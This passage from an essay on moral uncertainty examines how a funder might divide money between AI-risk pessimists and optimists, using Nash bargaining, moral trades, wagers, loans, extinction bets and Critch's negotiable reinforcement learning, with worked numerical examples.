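∏ means the product of all the worldviews' gains, and pᵢ is the credence in worldview i. This version drops the symmetry condition. With the same fallback as before, it gives testing 55 instead of 78, because the optimists' reluctance now has three times the weight of the pessimists' enthusiasm.

Maximising this product is equivalent to maximising the credence-weighted average of the logarithms of the gains. The logarithm falls steeply as a gain approaches zero, so any agreement that leaves one worldview with almost no gain scores badly. Maximising expected choiceworthiness averages the values themselves, so it adds no such penalty.

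Moore and colleagues describe a family of rules that ranges from maximising the sum of the parties' gains, through maximising their product, to maximising the smallest gain. With equal weights and the same fallback, the sum is largest when testing gets 100, the product when it gets 78, and the smaller gain when it gets 50. Only the product rule works without measuring the parties' gains on a common scale. For example, if the pessimists multiplied all their figures by ten, a funder who equalised the gains would cut testing from 50 to about 34.

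| Fallback | Rule | Testing (C) | Deployment (D) | Worth to pessimists | Worth to optimists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional shares | Equal exponents | 78 | 22 | 625 | 844 |
| Proportional shares | Credences as exponents | 55 | 45 | 438 | 891 |
| Proportional shares | Equal gains | 50 | 50 | 400 | 900 |
| Worst outcomes | Credences as exponents | 100 | 0 | 800 | 800 |

At equal credence, the two camps start from 50 each, and all four rules send the whole budget to testing.

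### What happens without a deal

The last row of the table uses one of the fallbacks that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider, in which every party gets the worst result that any available option could give it. Here that is 0 for both sides, although no way of spending the whole budget would give both sides 0. Both camps now gain so much from any agreement that the compromise receives the whole budget as long as the pessimists' credence lies between 0.2 and 0.8. At a credence of 0.1, the compromise would receive 50.

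They also consider a *random dictator*, a lottery in which each worldview's chance of deciding everything equals the credence in it. In the example, the lottery is worth 250 to the pessimists and 750 to the optimists, the same as proportional shares, because each unit of money is worth as much as the last. The two fallbacks differ in value when returns diminish. If a quarter of the money does half as much good as all of it, a guaranteed quarter is worth twice as much to the pessimists as a one-in-four chance of controlling everything.

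Another option is to treat doing nothing as the fallback. If that means leaving the money unspent, both sides get 0 again and testing receives everything. But if it means repeating last year's budget, and all of that went to deployment, the optimists already have their best possible result, so they would reject every change and testing would receive nothing. The choice of fallback alone can therefore move testing's share from none of the money to all of it.

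The worst-outcome fallback also lets hopeless options influence the result. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Abdullah, who runs a grant programme and has four applications. He has credence in two versions of utilitarianism, one that counts all sentient creatures and one that counts only humans.

| Application | All sentient creatures | Humans only |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
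| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease of humans and some animals | 15 | 9 |
| Migraine research that injects rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

The rat experiments are no better than any other application on either theory, so Abdullah should choose as if he had never received that application. Suppose he has equal credence in the two theories and multiplies their gains over their worst outcomes. Without the rat experiments, the worst outcomes are 10 and 0, so the disease project scores 5 × 9 = 45, while cash and leaflets each score 0. With the rat experiments, the worst outcomes are −50 and 0, so cash scores 60 × 10 = 600 and the disease project 65 × 9 = 585. Abdullah therefore switches to cash because of a proposal he would never fund. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest ignoring any option that is worse than some other option on both theories when finding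 the worst outcomes, which makes the disease project the choice again.

That repair doesn't help when a terrible outcome is a serious possibility on one worldview, as it is for AI. Suppose a regulator with equal credence in the two camps must choose between light rules and mandatory testing. Compared with the present, light rules are worth 1 to the pessimists and 6 to the optimists, and mandatory testing is worth 4 and 2. The products are 6 and 8, so mandatory testing wins. But suppose gains are measured from each camp's worst outcome instead. For the pessimists that is extinction, 1,000 units below the present, and for the optimists it is a total ban on AI, 10 units below. Light rules then score 1,001 × 16 = 16,016 and mandatory testing 1,004 × 12 = 12,048, so light rules win. The worse the pessimists think a catastrophe would be, the more they appear to gain from any deal, and the less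 their preference between the two policies counts. A funder who wants to take their fears seriously should avoid using the worst outcomes as the fallback.

People who have tried the method on real questions report similar difficulties. Rethink Priorities' *Moral Parliament Tool* lets users give worldviews seats, choose a rule and see how it would divide money among charitable projects. One of its builders described his results in a comment on John's *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures* (2025), which argues that giving everyone a say hedges against one mistaken moral theory taking control. He found the results very sensitive to the fallback. When each worldview could fall back on its own share of the budget, it usually had a project that suited it so well that it preferred its share to any compromise. Setting the fallback at a neutral zero produced compromises, but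 many of the worldviews would rather have kept their shares. This preference explains why, in a test of the tool with worldviews based on a survey of effective altruists, Nash bargaining and the moral marketplace spread the money in much the same way and more widely than any other rule.

### The moral marketplace

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt let theorists choose any fallback that is reasonably simple and gives plausible verdicts. This makes the approach hard to test, since a bad verdict may only mean that the theorist chose the wrong fallback. Kaczmarek and colleagues give a reason for using the proportional split as the fallback: in their marketplace, as in Lloyd's property rights theory, each theory's representative starts with a share of the resources to spend or trade. When several contracts would suit everybody, they use the Nash solution with equal exponents to choose among them.

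When the causes are independent, as with deworming and soup kitchens, no contract helps and the money stays split. A contract does help in the procreation case. The fallback there is an even split between fertility and contraception, which is worth 0 on both theories, so the gains equal the values of Jane's options, 10f − 10c + 3m and −10f + 10c + 3m, where f, c and m are the fractions of her money that go to fertility, contraception and malaria nets. The gains add up to 6m, which is at most 6, and two positive numbers with a sum of at most 6 have the largest product, 9, when both are 3. This happens only when all the money goes to nets, so the representatives agree on that.

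In the Happier Lives Institute paper, Plant doubted that such deals survive very unequal shares. If one theory has £1,000 and its opponent £1, he thought, the richer one might prefer to put up with a little opposition rather than compromise. This is true if the compromise is all-or-nothing. In Procreation, the theory that favours more people would refuse to spend everything on nets once it held more than 65% of the money. But it could still agree to move £1 to nets for every £1 its opponent moved, and both would gain. If the shares were 75% and 25%, the Nash solution would put about 55% of the money into nets and 45% into fertility. Pessimists and optimists who pay for opposing lobbyists could also gain from a partial deal, provided that there is something they both want and they can trust each other to stop.

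The marketplace also limits what a demanding worldview can require of people who mostly reject it. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine George, who has saved a few thousand dollars for his dream car. He mostly believes a common-sense morality that permits him to buy the car or give the money to charity, but he has some credence in Peter Singer's view that he must give it away. If he maximises expected choiceworthiness, even a small credence in Singer's view may oblige him to give everything, since common-sense morality also permits this. In the marketplace, Singer's representative controls only a small share of the money and has nothing to trade for the rest, so George may spend the rest on his car or give it away.

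Kaczmarek and colleagues use equal exponents, whereas Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use credences. Kaczmarek and colleagues say the difference does not matter for their purposes, but in the funder's budget it moves 23 of the 100 units. One argument for equal exponents is that the credences have already determined the shares, so using them again as exponents counts them twice. But equal exponents share a weakness with My Favourite Theory, because the result depends on how the funder divides up the worldviews. Suppose the funder splits the pessimists' worldview into two versions that agree about the value of everything, and gives each its own representative and half of the pessimists' share. If all three representatives' gains enter the product equally, testing's share rises from 78 to about 94. Splitting the optimists instead lowers it to about 63. With credences as exponents, neither split changes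 the result, because the exponents of the two halves add up to the original one.

Plant counts robustness to how one divides theories as an advantage of internal bargaining. The shares are robust in this way, but the contracts are not when the exponents are equal. A funder who uses the marketplace could weight the exponents and accept the double counting, or fix the list of worldviews before looking at the options.

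### Stakes, scales and fanaticism

Averaging also favours testing in the funder's budget. Weighted by credence, a unit of money is worth 2.5 in S, 7.5 in D and 8 in C. But this result assumes that the two camps' scales are comparable. If the pessimists multiply all their figures by more than 12, averaging sends the whole budget to safety research. If the optimists multiply theirs by more than four-thirds, it all goes to deployment. Neither change affects the Nash solution, because multiplying one side's gains by a constant multiplies every product by the same constant.

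This protects a funder from a worldview that wins merely by claiming enormous stakes. The value each worldview places on one project relative to another still matters. Suppose the pessimists come to believe that safety research is ten times as valuable as they had thought, while testing stays at 8. Both sides now prefer a mixture of S and D to testing, so they abandon the deal and each spends its own share. Rethink Priorities found something similar with the Cassandra Fund, an imaginary project that raises public awareness of existential threats to get safety laws passed. The researchers first assumed that, if the project succeeded, its effects would be over a thousand times as large as those of a tuberculosis project, and it still did poorly under Nash bargaining. When they made its effects ten times larger again, it became a favourite under both Nash bargaining and expected choiceworthiness,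 though not under approval voting.

Ignoring the scales is harder to defend if pessimists and optimists care about the same thing. Suppose both want only to save lives, and the pessimists' figures are in thousands of lives while the optimists' are in single lives. Spending everything on safety research saves a million lives if the pessimists are right and none if they are wrong, so the funder can expect to save 250,000. The Nash agreement of 78 for testing and 22 for deployment saves 625,000 lives if the pessimists are right and 844 if the optimists are, so she can expect to save about 157,000. She gives up more than a third of the expected lives saved, and she can't justify this by saying that the two worldviews are impossible to compare. Her best defence is that the figure of a million may be badly wrong.

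Nash bargaining can also be fanatical, letting a worldview with very little credence get its way. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt work out when this happens, and the answer depends on the fallback if there is no agreement. Suppose the optimists have a credence of 0.99 and value continuing to develop AI at 10 and pausing at 0, while the pessimists have a credence of 0.01 and value these at 0 and 10. The fallback is worth 0 to the pessimists. If it is only slightly bad for the optimists, they dominate the agreement. But if it is more than 990 units worse for them than a pause, the Nash solution with credences as exponents is a complete pause, because the optimists need an agreement so badly that they concede everything. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say it is unclear whether real cases meet this condition, and they also doubt that fanaticism is always a mistake.

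In this example the majority loses because it fears a breakdown, not because the minority makes enormous claims. Since the breakdown is imaginary, the funder can avoid this by choosing a milder fallback, and proportional shares are the safest choice. If the funder gives the pessimists a credence of 0.01, proportional shares let the optimists spend 99% of the budget on deployment, so they will reject any deal worth less to them. With equal exponents, testing then gets about 3.

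### Splitting the pot or gambling it

In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively preferred maximising expected choiceworthiness to bargaining. In the version published in 2024, which Kaczmarek and colleagues quote, they write that bargaining is not obviously superior, but "neither is it clearly inferior". How evenly matched the two approaches are depends on two issues besides fanaticism.

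Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe James, who must divide a fixed sum between poverty and animal welfare and doesn't know how much animals matter. Many people in his position feel strongly drawn to splitting the money. With the worst outcomes as the fallback, Nash bargaining leads to a split even if returns never diminish, and the shares are then in proportion to James's credences. But it rates a weighted lottery for the whole sum as equally good. If he has a credence of 0.6 in the theory that favours poverty relief, a 60% chance that all the money goes to poverty is worth as much on each theory as a guaranteed 60% share.

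Few people who want to split the money would be equally happy to toss a coin for it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt conclude that the bargaining approach captures the wrong kind of caution. It protects against a result that is bad according to one theory, but not against a gamble that might turn out terribly according to every theory. They would explain the intuition in favour of splitting by diminishing returns where those exist, and reject it elsewhere.

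They consider the reply that if every donor in James's position ran a lottery, the total would end up split anyway. They reject it because it solves a coordination problem between donors without resolving James's own uncertainty. The moral marketplace offers a better reply. A lottery is worth no more to either representative than the split, so neither has a reason to give up its share. The issue is less pressing for a large AI funder because returns usually diminish, and both camps would then prefer a secure share to a gamble with the same average size.

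The preference for gambles can also be strict. Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, considers an arbitrator who must give one indivisible item to one of two people. The Nash solution is to toss a coin, and the arbitrator must strictly prefer the toss to handing the item to either person. This contradicts expected utility theory, in which a coin toss is worth the average of its two outcomes and so can't be worth more than both. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt knew that their approach breaks one of the theory's axioms, but they didn't count this against it, since any method that truly differs from maximising expected choiceworthiness must break at least one.

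Peitler does count it as a fault. He grants that a coin toss can look attractive, but he thinks this is because people may care about fair treatment for its own sake, the arbitrator may need to break a tie, or the toss may stop a biased arbitrator from helping a favourite. To set these reasons aside, he asks readers to imagine an unbiased arbitrator who tosses the coin in secret. He proposes *relative utilitarianism* instead, in which the arbitrator scores each party's fallback 0 and its best attainable result 1, then picks the option with the highest total. Like Nash bargaining, this ignores the original scales, but it never requires a lottery.

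In the funder's budget, with proportional shares as the fallback, the unweighted version of his rule gives testing all 100. If the funder weights the scores by credence, testing's share drops to 31, where the pessimists gain nothing from the deal. Small changes in the weights can therefore swing the result from one end of the range to the other, as under ordinary averaging. The Nash product moves between the ends gradually as the weights change, which gives a funder who is unsure of her credences some reason to prefer it.

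### Jenny's two choices

The other issue is the *small-worlds problem*: the verdict depends on whether the decision-maker bargains over her decisions together or one at a time. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Jenny can either kill one person or let two others die. She also has $1 million to give either to homeless people or to work on reducing the risk of human extinction. She is evenly divided between total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. Utilitarianism slightly favours killing the one and strongly favours spending on extinction risk. Common-sense morality strongly opposes killing and slightly favours helping the homeless. In the table, the utilitarian value comes first.

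| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Give to extinction-risk work | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Give to homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If the two theories bargain over both decisions at once, with the worst outcomes as the fallback, they compromise. Utilitarianism gets the donation, common sense gets its ban on killing, and each receives 9 of a possible 10. If they bargain over each decision separately, they have nothing to trade, because each decision has only two options and they disagree about which is better. The Nash solution is then to toss a fair coin for each decision, so Jenny ends up with each combination a quarter of the time, which is worth 0 on average to both theories. If she instead maximises expected choiceworthiness on a common scale, she reaches the compromise whether she takes the decisions together or separately.

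As with the moral parliament, a single bargain over everything Jenny will ever do is impractical, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt object that any smaller bargain has arbitrary boundaries. The same problem arises in AI policy, where the parliament's trade between licences and research funding would disappear if a government scheduled the two for different sessions.

Plant doesn't think the objection counts against bargaining in principle. He imagines a student who is torn between AI safety and global poverty and must choose both a career and where to donate. Making the decisions separately would mean splitting each in proportion, but a career split between two fields is unlikely to succeed in either. If the student considers both decisions at once, they might specialise in one cause and donate mostly to the other. Plant sees this as a reminder that planning a life is complicated even without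 moral doubts.

Kaczmarek and colleagues answer the charge of arbitrariness with a principle they call *decisionism*, under which the bargaining options should be all the plans the decision-maker can decide on now. Almost nobody can decide now on every action for the rest of her life. But Jenny can easily decide on any of the four combinations, so the theories should bargain over all four, and she should spare the one and fund the extinction-risk work. Kaczmarek and colleagues leave open exactly what it takes to be able to decide on something. They add that the small-worlds problem also affects a version of maximising expected choiceworthiness that rescales theories to make them comparable, so critics who need such rescaling can't treat the problem as unique to bargaining.

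Decisionism works well in Jenny's case because all her options are simple and already available. It is harder to apply to institutions, because what they can decide depends partly on how they have organised themselves. A foundation that plans five years ahead could find trades that one with annual budgets would miss, even if the two had identical credences and values. Its staff could also abuse the agenda, for example by scheduling a vote on safety grants months before the vote on deployment grants so that the weaker side has nothing to trade. Decisionism rules this out wherever the board could have taken both decisions in one meeting. It helps less when a later decision depends on models that nobody has built yet, because the board can promise its vote now but may be unable to keep that promise once it learns the facts.

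## Trades, bets and loans between worldviews

Worldviews that can rely on each other's promises about later decisions can move money between causes, years and possible futures. A funder may give each of three worldviews a third of her budget, and most of the money may still go to one worldview's favourite projects with the agreement of the other two. Rethink Priorities sorts the deals that could lead to this into compromises, trades, wagers, loans and common cause. In any of these deals, money moves from global health to AI safety only if the people speaking for global health expect to gain by their own standards. If the funder instead moves the money because she has changed her mind and decided that AI safety is urgent, she owes the health worldview nothing.

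### Compromises, trades and common cause

In a compromise, two worldviews put money into a project that is neither side's favourite. Suppose each has $100 and sees no value in the other's favourite. If they put the combined $200 into a shared project, each gains if a dollar does more than half as much good there as in its own favourite. Rethink Priorities' rule of thumb is therefore to expect a compromise only on projects that every party thinks are at least half as promising as its favourite. Diminishing returns raise this threshold, because the second $100 achieves less than the first. Perhaps few projects meet it, since the main worldviews in effective altruism favour different groups (animals, people alive now or future generations) and each gives much less weight to the others' groups. Pandemic prevention is a possible exception because it protects both present and future people.

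The rule assumes that both sides contribute equally. Suppose pessimists rate a dollar spent on shared security testing at 0.7 of a dollar spent on their favourite project, and optimists rate it at 0.4 of a dollar spent on theirs. If the pessimists pay $65 and the optimists $35, both gain, because the $100 of testing is worth as much to them as $70 and $40 spent on their respective favourites. With constant returns, some split of the cost benefits both sides whenever the two ratings add up to more than 1.

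Two sides can accept a compromise they value less when their favourite options work against each other. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) imagines Rebecca, who plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity, and Christopher, who plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. Their gifts would roughly cancel out, so both would rather send the $2,000 to Oxfam, even if they care much less about Oxfam's work. As in Procreation, they could still strike a partial deal if Christopher had planned to give more than Rebecca.

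The deal can be worthwhile even if the gifts don't cancel exactly. If each donor thinks their own campaigners are twice as effective as the other side's, each sees the two gifts as equivalent to $500 for their own side. The deal is then worthwhile if a dollar does more than a quarter as much good at Oxfam as in their campaign. If each thinks their own side is ten times as effective, the threshold rises to 0.45. It approaches one half, the threshold for an ordinary compromise, as the other side's campaign seems closer to harmless. Pessimists and optimists who fund opposing lobbyists on AI rules may therefore miss good deals if each side overrates its own arguments.

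Ord calls such a deal a *moral trade*, meaning a trade made possible by differences in moral views. The views need not be opposed. In another of his examples, Paul becomes a vegetarian to please Victoria, who cares about animals, and in return she gives 1% of her income to fight global poverty, Paul's main concern. Few institutions exist for trades like these. In the 2000 US presidential election, websites paired supporters of Ralph Nader in closely fought states with supporters of Al Gore in safe ones, who agreed to vote for each other's candidate. Each swap gave Gore a vote where it might change the result without reducing Nader's national vote share, which had to reach 5% for him to get federal funding. Before the 2012 election, Repledge.com planned to pair donations meant for the two main parties and send the money to charity instead, but it closed before making any trades, apparently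 because of unresolved legal questions.

Ord thinks the main practical obstacle is trust. Each side must believe that the other will do its part and would not have done it anyway. If optimists offer to stop lobbying against licences for AI developers, for example, the pessimists need to know that the optimists wouldn't have had to stop anyway because they were running out of money. A market in such promises could also tempt people to start doing something objectionable so that others will pay them to stop. Trades to reduce side effects also require each side's projects to harm something the other cares about. AI safety work might have bad effects on animals or the climate, but animal and climate projects hardly affect AI, so AI funders have little reason to make this kind of deal.

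Worldviews have *common cause* when they depend on the same donors, staff or reputation. For example, a scandal in effective altruism's AI work could reduce donations to its global health charities. Each worldview therefore has a reason to help the others succeed and to avoid projects that would embarrass them. Rethink Priorities imagines animal advocates who would like to spend all their money on insects but keep funding campaigns for chickens because they fear that the other worldviews would disown them. This cooperation lasts only while belonging to the group is worth more than the concessions. It also favours respectable projects, which is a drawback if the unpopular worldview is right.

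### Gains from disagreeing about the facts

The AI camps disagree mainly about facts, while Ord's term covers trades that arise from different moral views. But he notes that different beliefs also give people a reason to trade, as when one investor expects a share price to rise and another expects it to fall. In a *wager*, the parties agree now to transfer money later, depending on what happens.

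In this invented case, pessimists think there is a 60% chance of rapid AI progress by a set date, and sceptics think there is a 20% chance. The sceptics lend the pessimists 10 now. The pessimists repay an amount R if progress is slow and nothing if it is rapid.

- The pessimists think there is a 40% chance that they will have to repay, so they expect to pay 0.4 × R. This is less than 10 if R is below 25.
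- The sceptics think there is an 80% chance of repayment, so they expect to receive 0.8 × R. This is more than 10 if R is above 12.5.

Both sides expect to gain from any R between 12.5 and 25. If they agreed about the odds, the two limits would be equal and no R would give both an expected gain. If each side values money in proportion to the amount, the Nash solution is the midpoint, 18.75. Real negotiators could settle anywhere in the range, so the result may depend on negotiating skill, which *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* treats as arbitrary.

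A single funder should be warier of this loan than the camps are. The total amount of money is the same whatever happens, so the camps' agreement is another case of spurious unanimity. If the funder gives rapid progress a 40% chance and R is about 16.7, she expects the repayment to equal the loan, so the deal only adds risk. A wager is useful to her only if it moves money to where it will do more good.

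A bet can benefit both sides even when they agree on the odds. Suppose a safety pool and a health pool both put the chance of rapid AI progress at 60%, and money spent on safety now does twice as much good if progress is rapid. Getting 10 from the health pool now is worth 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 10 = 16 to the safety pool, so its managers would promise to repay up to 16 ÷ 0.4 = 40 if progress is slow. The health pool's managers would accept anything above 10 ÷ 0.4 = 25, so both pools gain from a repayment between 25 and 40. Rethink Priorities calls this a bet for leverage. It also describes insurance, in which a worldview pays a fee in return for extra money if its worst case starts to look likely.

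Ordinary loans, which the borrower must repay whatever happens, suit worldviews whose best opportunities come in different years, as in the swap between AI safety and global health. Some advocates of AI safety argue that the next decade is decisive and that the poor will still need help afterwards. In effect, they are asking for a very large loan. The lenders would not be repaid if the money failed to prevent an AI catastrophe, so they should ask for a good deal more than they lend.

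In 2018 Open Philanthropy considered similar deals between its own pools of money. Representatives of the long-term and near-term worldviews might agree to give the long-term pool extra money if the risk of permanent civilisational collapse within 100 years seems to rise above some level, and the near-term pool extra if it seems to fall below another. Open Philanthropy also considered enforcing *fairness agreements*, which are deals the representatives never made but would have made before anyone knew much about the main risks. Holden Karnofsky expected these to favour long-term causes, because risks from AI seemed to make the present an unusually good time to influence the future. Such agreements are difficult to apply because somebody has to decide afterwards what people would have expected beforehand, already knowing which worldview stands to gain.

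### Betting on extinction

In a bet on human extinction, the optimist has to pay first, because if the pessimist wins, nobody will be left to pay or to use the money. The pessimist then repays a larger sum if humanity survives. The sceptics' loan has the same structure.

The economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky made such a bet in 2017, and Caplan's *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* sets out the terms. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI that humans do not control has not ended the world before 1 January 2030. The world counts as not having ended if biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface. Caplan would also win if somebody deliberately used an AI under their control to end the world. If Yudkowsky dies, the debt passes to his heir, provided that the heir inherits more than $200 from him.

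Doubling money in just under 13 years takes a real return of about 5.5% a year, so Caplan regards the bet mainly as one that real interest rates will stay below that level. The terms are weaker evidence of Yudkowsky's beliefs than they seem, because the chance of doom by 2030 at which he would break even depends on the interest he could earn. If he could earn none above inflation, he would expect to profit only if he put that chance above 50%. If he could earn 2% a year above inflation, his $100 would grow to about $129, and a chance of about 35% would be enough. He also may not have been trying to profit. The terms required Caplan to announce that Yudkowsky strongly prefers that the world survive and was trying to exploit Caplan's perfect record of winning bets.

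In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Grilo (2024) describes a larger bet, which he made to raise more money for animal welfare. He gave Colbourn €10,000, and Colbourn owes €20,000 if AI has not killed everyone by the end of 2027. Colbourn thought AI would match human abilities in general within five years, and that doom would then be about 90% likely. He planned to give the money to PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems. He thought $10,000 would do much more for PauseAI in 2024 than $19,000 would at the end of 2027.

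Default was a serious concern. Grilo calculated that he needed to get back 1.20 times his stake, equivalent to 5% a year, so the bet was worthwhile if he could expect at least 60% of the promised repayment. He decided he could, based on what he knew about Colbourn. Colbourn had spent nearly a year publicly offering similar terms on sums of up to $250,000 and had found only one taker, for about $30.

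*Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) describes a bet with Colbourn on the same terms as the 2017 one. Caplan pays Colbourn $250 now, and Colbourn owes $500, adjusted for inflation, in 2030. Colbourn is in effect borrowing at more than 19% a year above inflation. Caplan says he has never met a pessimist who was borrowing heavily to enjoy their last years, as he thinks people who took such forecasts seriously would. This is weak evidence that pessimists are insincere, because they may want the money to prevent the catastrophe, as Colbourn does, and someone who is 50% sure of doom still has an even chance of having to repay the debt.

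Camps can avoid the payment problem by betting on events after which everyone can still pay. Caplan reports in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* that Karnofsky wins $5,000 if Caplan judges it plausible that the world economy has met at least one test of dramatic change by the end of 2044. Karnofsky expects dramatic change but has not decided whether it will be good or bad, so the bet concerns the size of AI's effects more than their danger. Pessimists and optimists who agree about the size would need to bet on something more closely tied to danger, such as serious accidents.

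### Weights that follow predictions

A bet of this kind can also be built into a plan that one institution carries out for two parties. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch 2017), whose approach Ngo compared with his own proposal, works out how such a plan must behave. Two parties with different beliefs and values agree in advance on a policy for a machine that will act for both of them. The policy should be Pareto-optimal, with each party judging it by its own beliefs.

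His example is a robot that must divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure that it will look red to the robot and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives Alice the whole cake when it looks red and Bob the whole cake when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. A robot that added up Alice's and Bob's values with fixed weights could not follow this policy, because neither person's values depend on the colour. With weights of one half, for instance, it would always prefer splitting the cake, worth 20, to giving one person all of it, worth 15.

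Critch proves that a policy is Pareto-optimal only if the parties' weights change as events unfold. At each step, the machine must choose the action that maximises

w₁ × P₁ × E₁ + w₂ × P₂ × E₂

Here w₁ is the first party's starting weight, P₁ is the probability this party gave to everything the machine has observed so far, and E₁ is the value this party now expects from the action. The other party's symbols are defined the same way. A party that predicted events well gains influence over what happens next. The table applies this rule with starting weights of 0.25 for the pessimists and 0.75 for the sceptics.

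| | Pessimists | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weight | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Probability given to rapid progress | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| If progress is rapid: weight × probability | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| New weight, rescaled to add up to 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| If progress is slow: weight × probability | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| New weight, rescaled to add up to 1 | 0.14 | 0.86 |

If every doubling of a cause's funds adds the same amount of good, the best division of a budget of 100 follows the weights. The pessimists then get 50 if progress is rapid and about 14 if it is slow, so they expect 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 14.3 = 35.7. The sceptics expect 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 85.7 = 78.6. Both expect more than the 25 and 75 they would get from fixed shares. Their expectations add up to 114 although there is only 100 to spend, which is another case of spurious unanimity.

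*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) tests the rule on an agent that moves across a grid. One party wanted the agent to reach one goal and believed that every move would succeed. The other party wanted it to reach a different goal and believed that each move had a 20% chance of slipping. In a world without slips, the agent first headed for the second party's goal. After eight successful moves, that party's weight relative to the other's had fallen to 0.8⁸, or about a sixth of its starting value, and the agent turned towards the first party's goal. In a world with slips, the agent's first move slipped, and the party that had ruled out slips permanently lost all its weight. Sceptics who gave rapid AI progress no chance would likewise lose all their weight if it happened.

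A funder who treats the weights as her credences would get the same numbers from Bayes' rule. The meaning differs, though, because Critch's rule gives a party's values more influence when its forecasts are right. If the pessimists also care more than the sceptics about future generations, rapid AI progress would give that concern more weight, even though the speed of progress is not evidence about ethics. Critch concedes that people often regard such mixing of facts and values as an error, but he argues that parties who refuse it will miss deals that both of them want. This argument suits his main case, two countries that might otherwise race to build separate AI systems, because each will keep its own values. A single funder can do better by updating her beliefs about AI progress without changing her credences in moral theories.

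The theorem also assumes that each party knows the other's beliefs and has already taken them into account. The Forecasting Research Institute's participants came close to this, but most camps have not tried. If one side has evidence that the other lacks, they should share information before they bet. Critch warns that parties may also misreport their beliefs or exaggerate how well they would do without a deal. Even if these problems are solved, the theorem does not set the starting weights. A policy that serves only one party is also Pareto-optimal, so the parties still have to bargain over the weights, and the outcome depends partly on how well each would do without a deal.

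### Default, enforcement and shrinking shares

A plan that both parties like at the start may look bad to one of them later. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) suggests that making the hidden bets in a contract explicit could help negotiations succeed, provided the parties will still honour the contract after one of them has lost. To see how tempting it would be to quit, Desai and colleagues simulated what the losing party could expect at each step of the grid experiment. In the world without slips, the loser's expected reward dropped sharply once the agent turned away from the loser's goal. In the slippery world, the loser knew after one move that the agent would never reach that goal.

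Borrowers may run out of money and default. The pessimists owe the sceptics R if AI progress is slow, which is also when donors are most likely to lose interest in AI risk. Suppose the pessimists receive 25 of a yearly budget of 100 and have promised to repay 18.75. If progress is slow and the funder cuts their share to 14, in line with the table, they owe more than they receive in a year. The cut has already moved money to the sceptics, so repaying the loan would make the pessimists pay twice for one wrong forecast. The funder should either keep the shares fixed and let the worldviews bet, or revise the shares herself.

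Borrowers can also default because they think it is right. If a dangerous new pandemic broke out just as the loan fell due, the pessimists might sincerely believe that fighting it mattered more than keeping their promise. Ord observes that under most forms of consequentialism, which judge acts only by their results, people should break an unenforceable deal if doing so wouldn't hurt their reputation. People whose worldview implies enormous stakes are therefore risky borrowers. People who think breaking promises is wrong in itself make better partners.

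Distrust can prevent a deal even if the borrower is honest. Suppose the pessimists intend to repay, but the sceptics think there is only an even chance of repayment if progress is slow. The sceptics now expect to get back 0.5 × 0.8 × R, so they want R to be above 25. The pessimists will not promise more than 25, so no deal is acceptable to both.

To enforce ordinary moral trades, Ord suggests regular checks on each other, legal penalties, or deposits that each side forfeits if it breaks the deal. Deposits don't suit a loan meant to let the borrower spend now, unless the borrower can pledge something else, such as a house. A common funder that keeps separate pools, as Coefficient Giving does, can simply deduct the repayment from the borrower's next budget. Separate donors can't do this and must rely on contracts or reputation. Even a common funder can fail to enforce a deal if its assets collapse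 or if its board decides that the borrower's cause has become too important to cut.

Lenders also face a risk when the borrower succeeds. Suppose a health pool and an AI safety pool each get 50 a year. The health pool lends 10, and a year later the safety pool repays 15. The safety pool spent the loan on research, recruitment and new projects, and the results persuaded the funder to raise that pool's share to 60. The health pool made 5 on the loan but now gets 10 less every year. It might have kept its share if it had invested the money in its own research and staff.

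This can be fair. If the new research shows that AI risk is more serious than the funder thought, she should want to move the money, whoever paid for the research. The loan is more objectionable if it changed her mind by paying for publicity or more staff to argue the safety pool's case, because the health pool then financed its rival's influence. The funder can protect lenders by fixing the shares until the borrower repays, but then she must ignore any real evidence that appears in the meantime. She could also let the lender charge more, though its managers would have to guess how much a successful loan might reduce their share.

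## Where the weights come from and how much the rule matters

Trades, bets and loans all start from shares that somebody has set. A funder who gives the pessimists 20% of her budget and one who gives them 60% can follow the same procedure but fund very different projects. Both have to defend their numbers and the rule that turns those numbers into a decision.

### Five ways to set the weights

Most philosophers take the weights from the credences of the person who is deciding, which assumes that her credences are precise enough to use. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology*, which explains how the research organisation divides the money in its donor fund, says there is no clear-cut way to set them. Davis (2025), its chief executive, argues in *We Should Be More Uncertain About Cause Prioritization Based on Philosophical Arguments* that they should usually be low. He imagines ten rival accounts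 of a question such as the origin of life, which biologists have disputed for decades with little hope of decisive evidence. He thinks an outsider should give no account much more than 0.1, and a biologist no account much more than 0.2, however confident the biologists sound. The AI dispute differs because some of the evidence will arrive, but resolving the best cruxes in the Forecasting Research Institute's collaboration would close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides.

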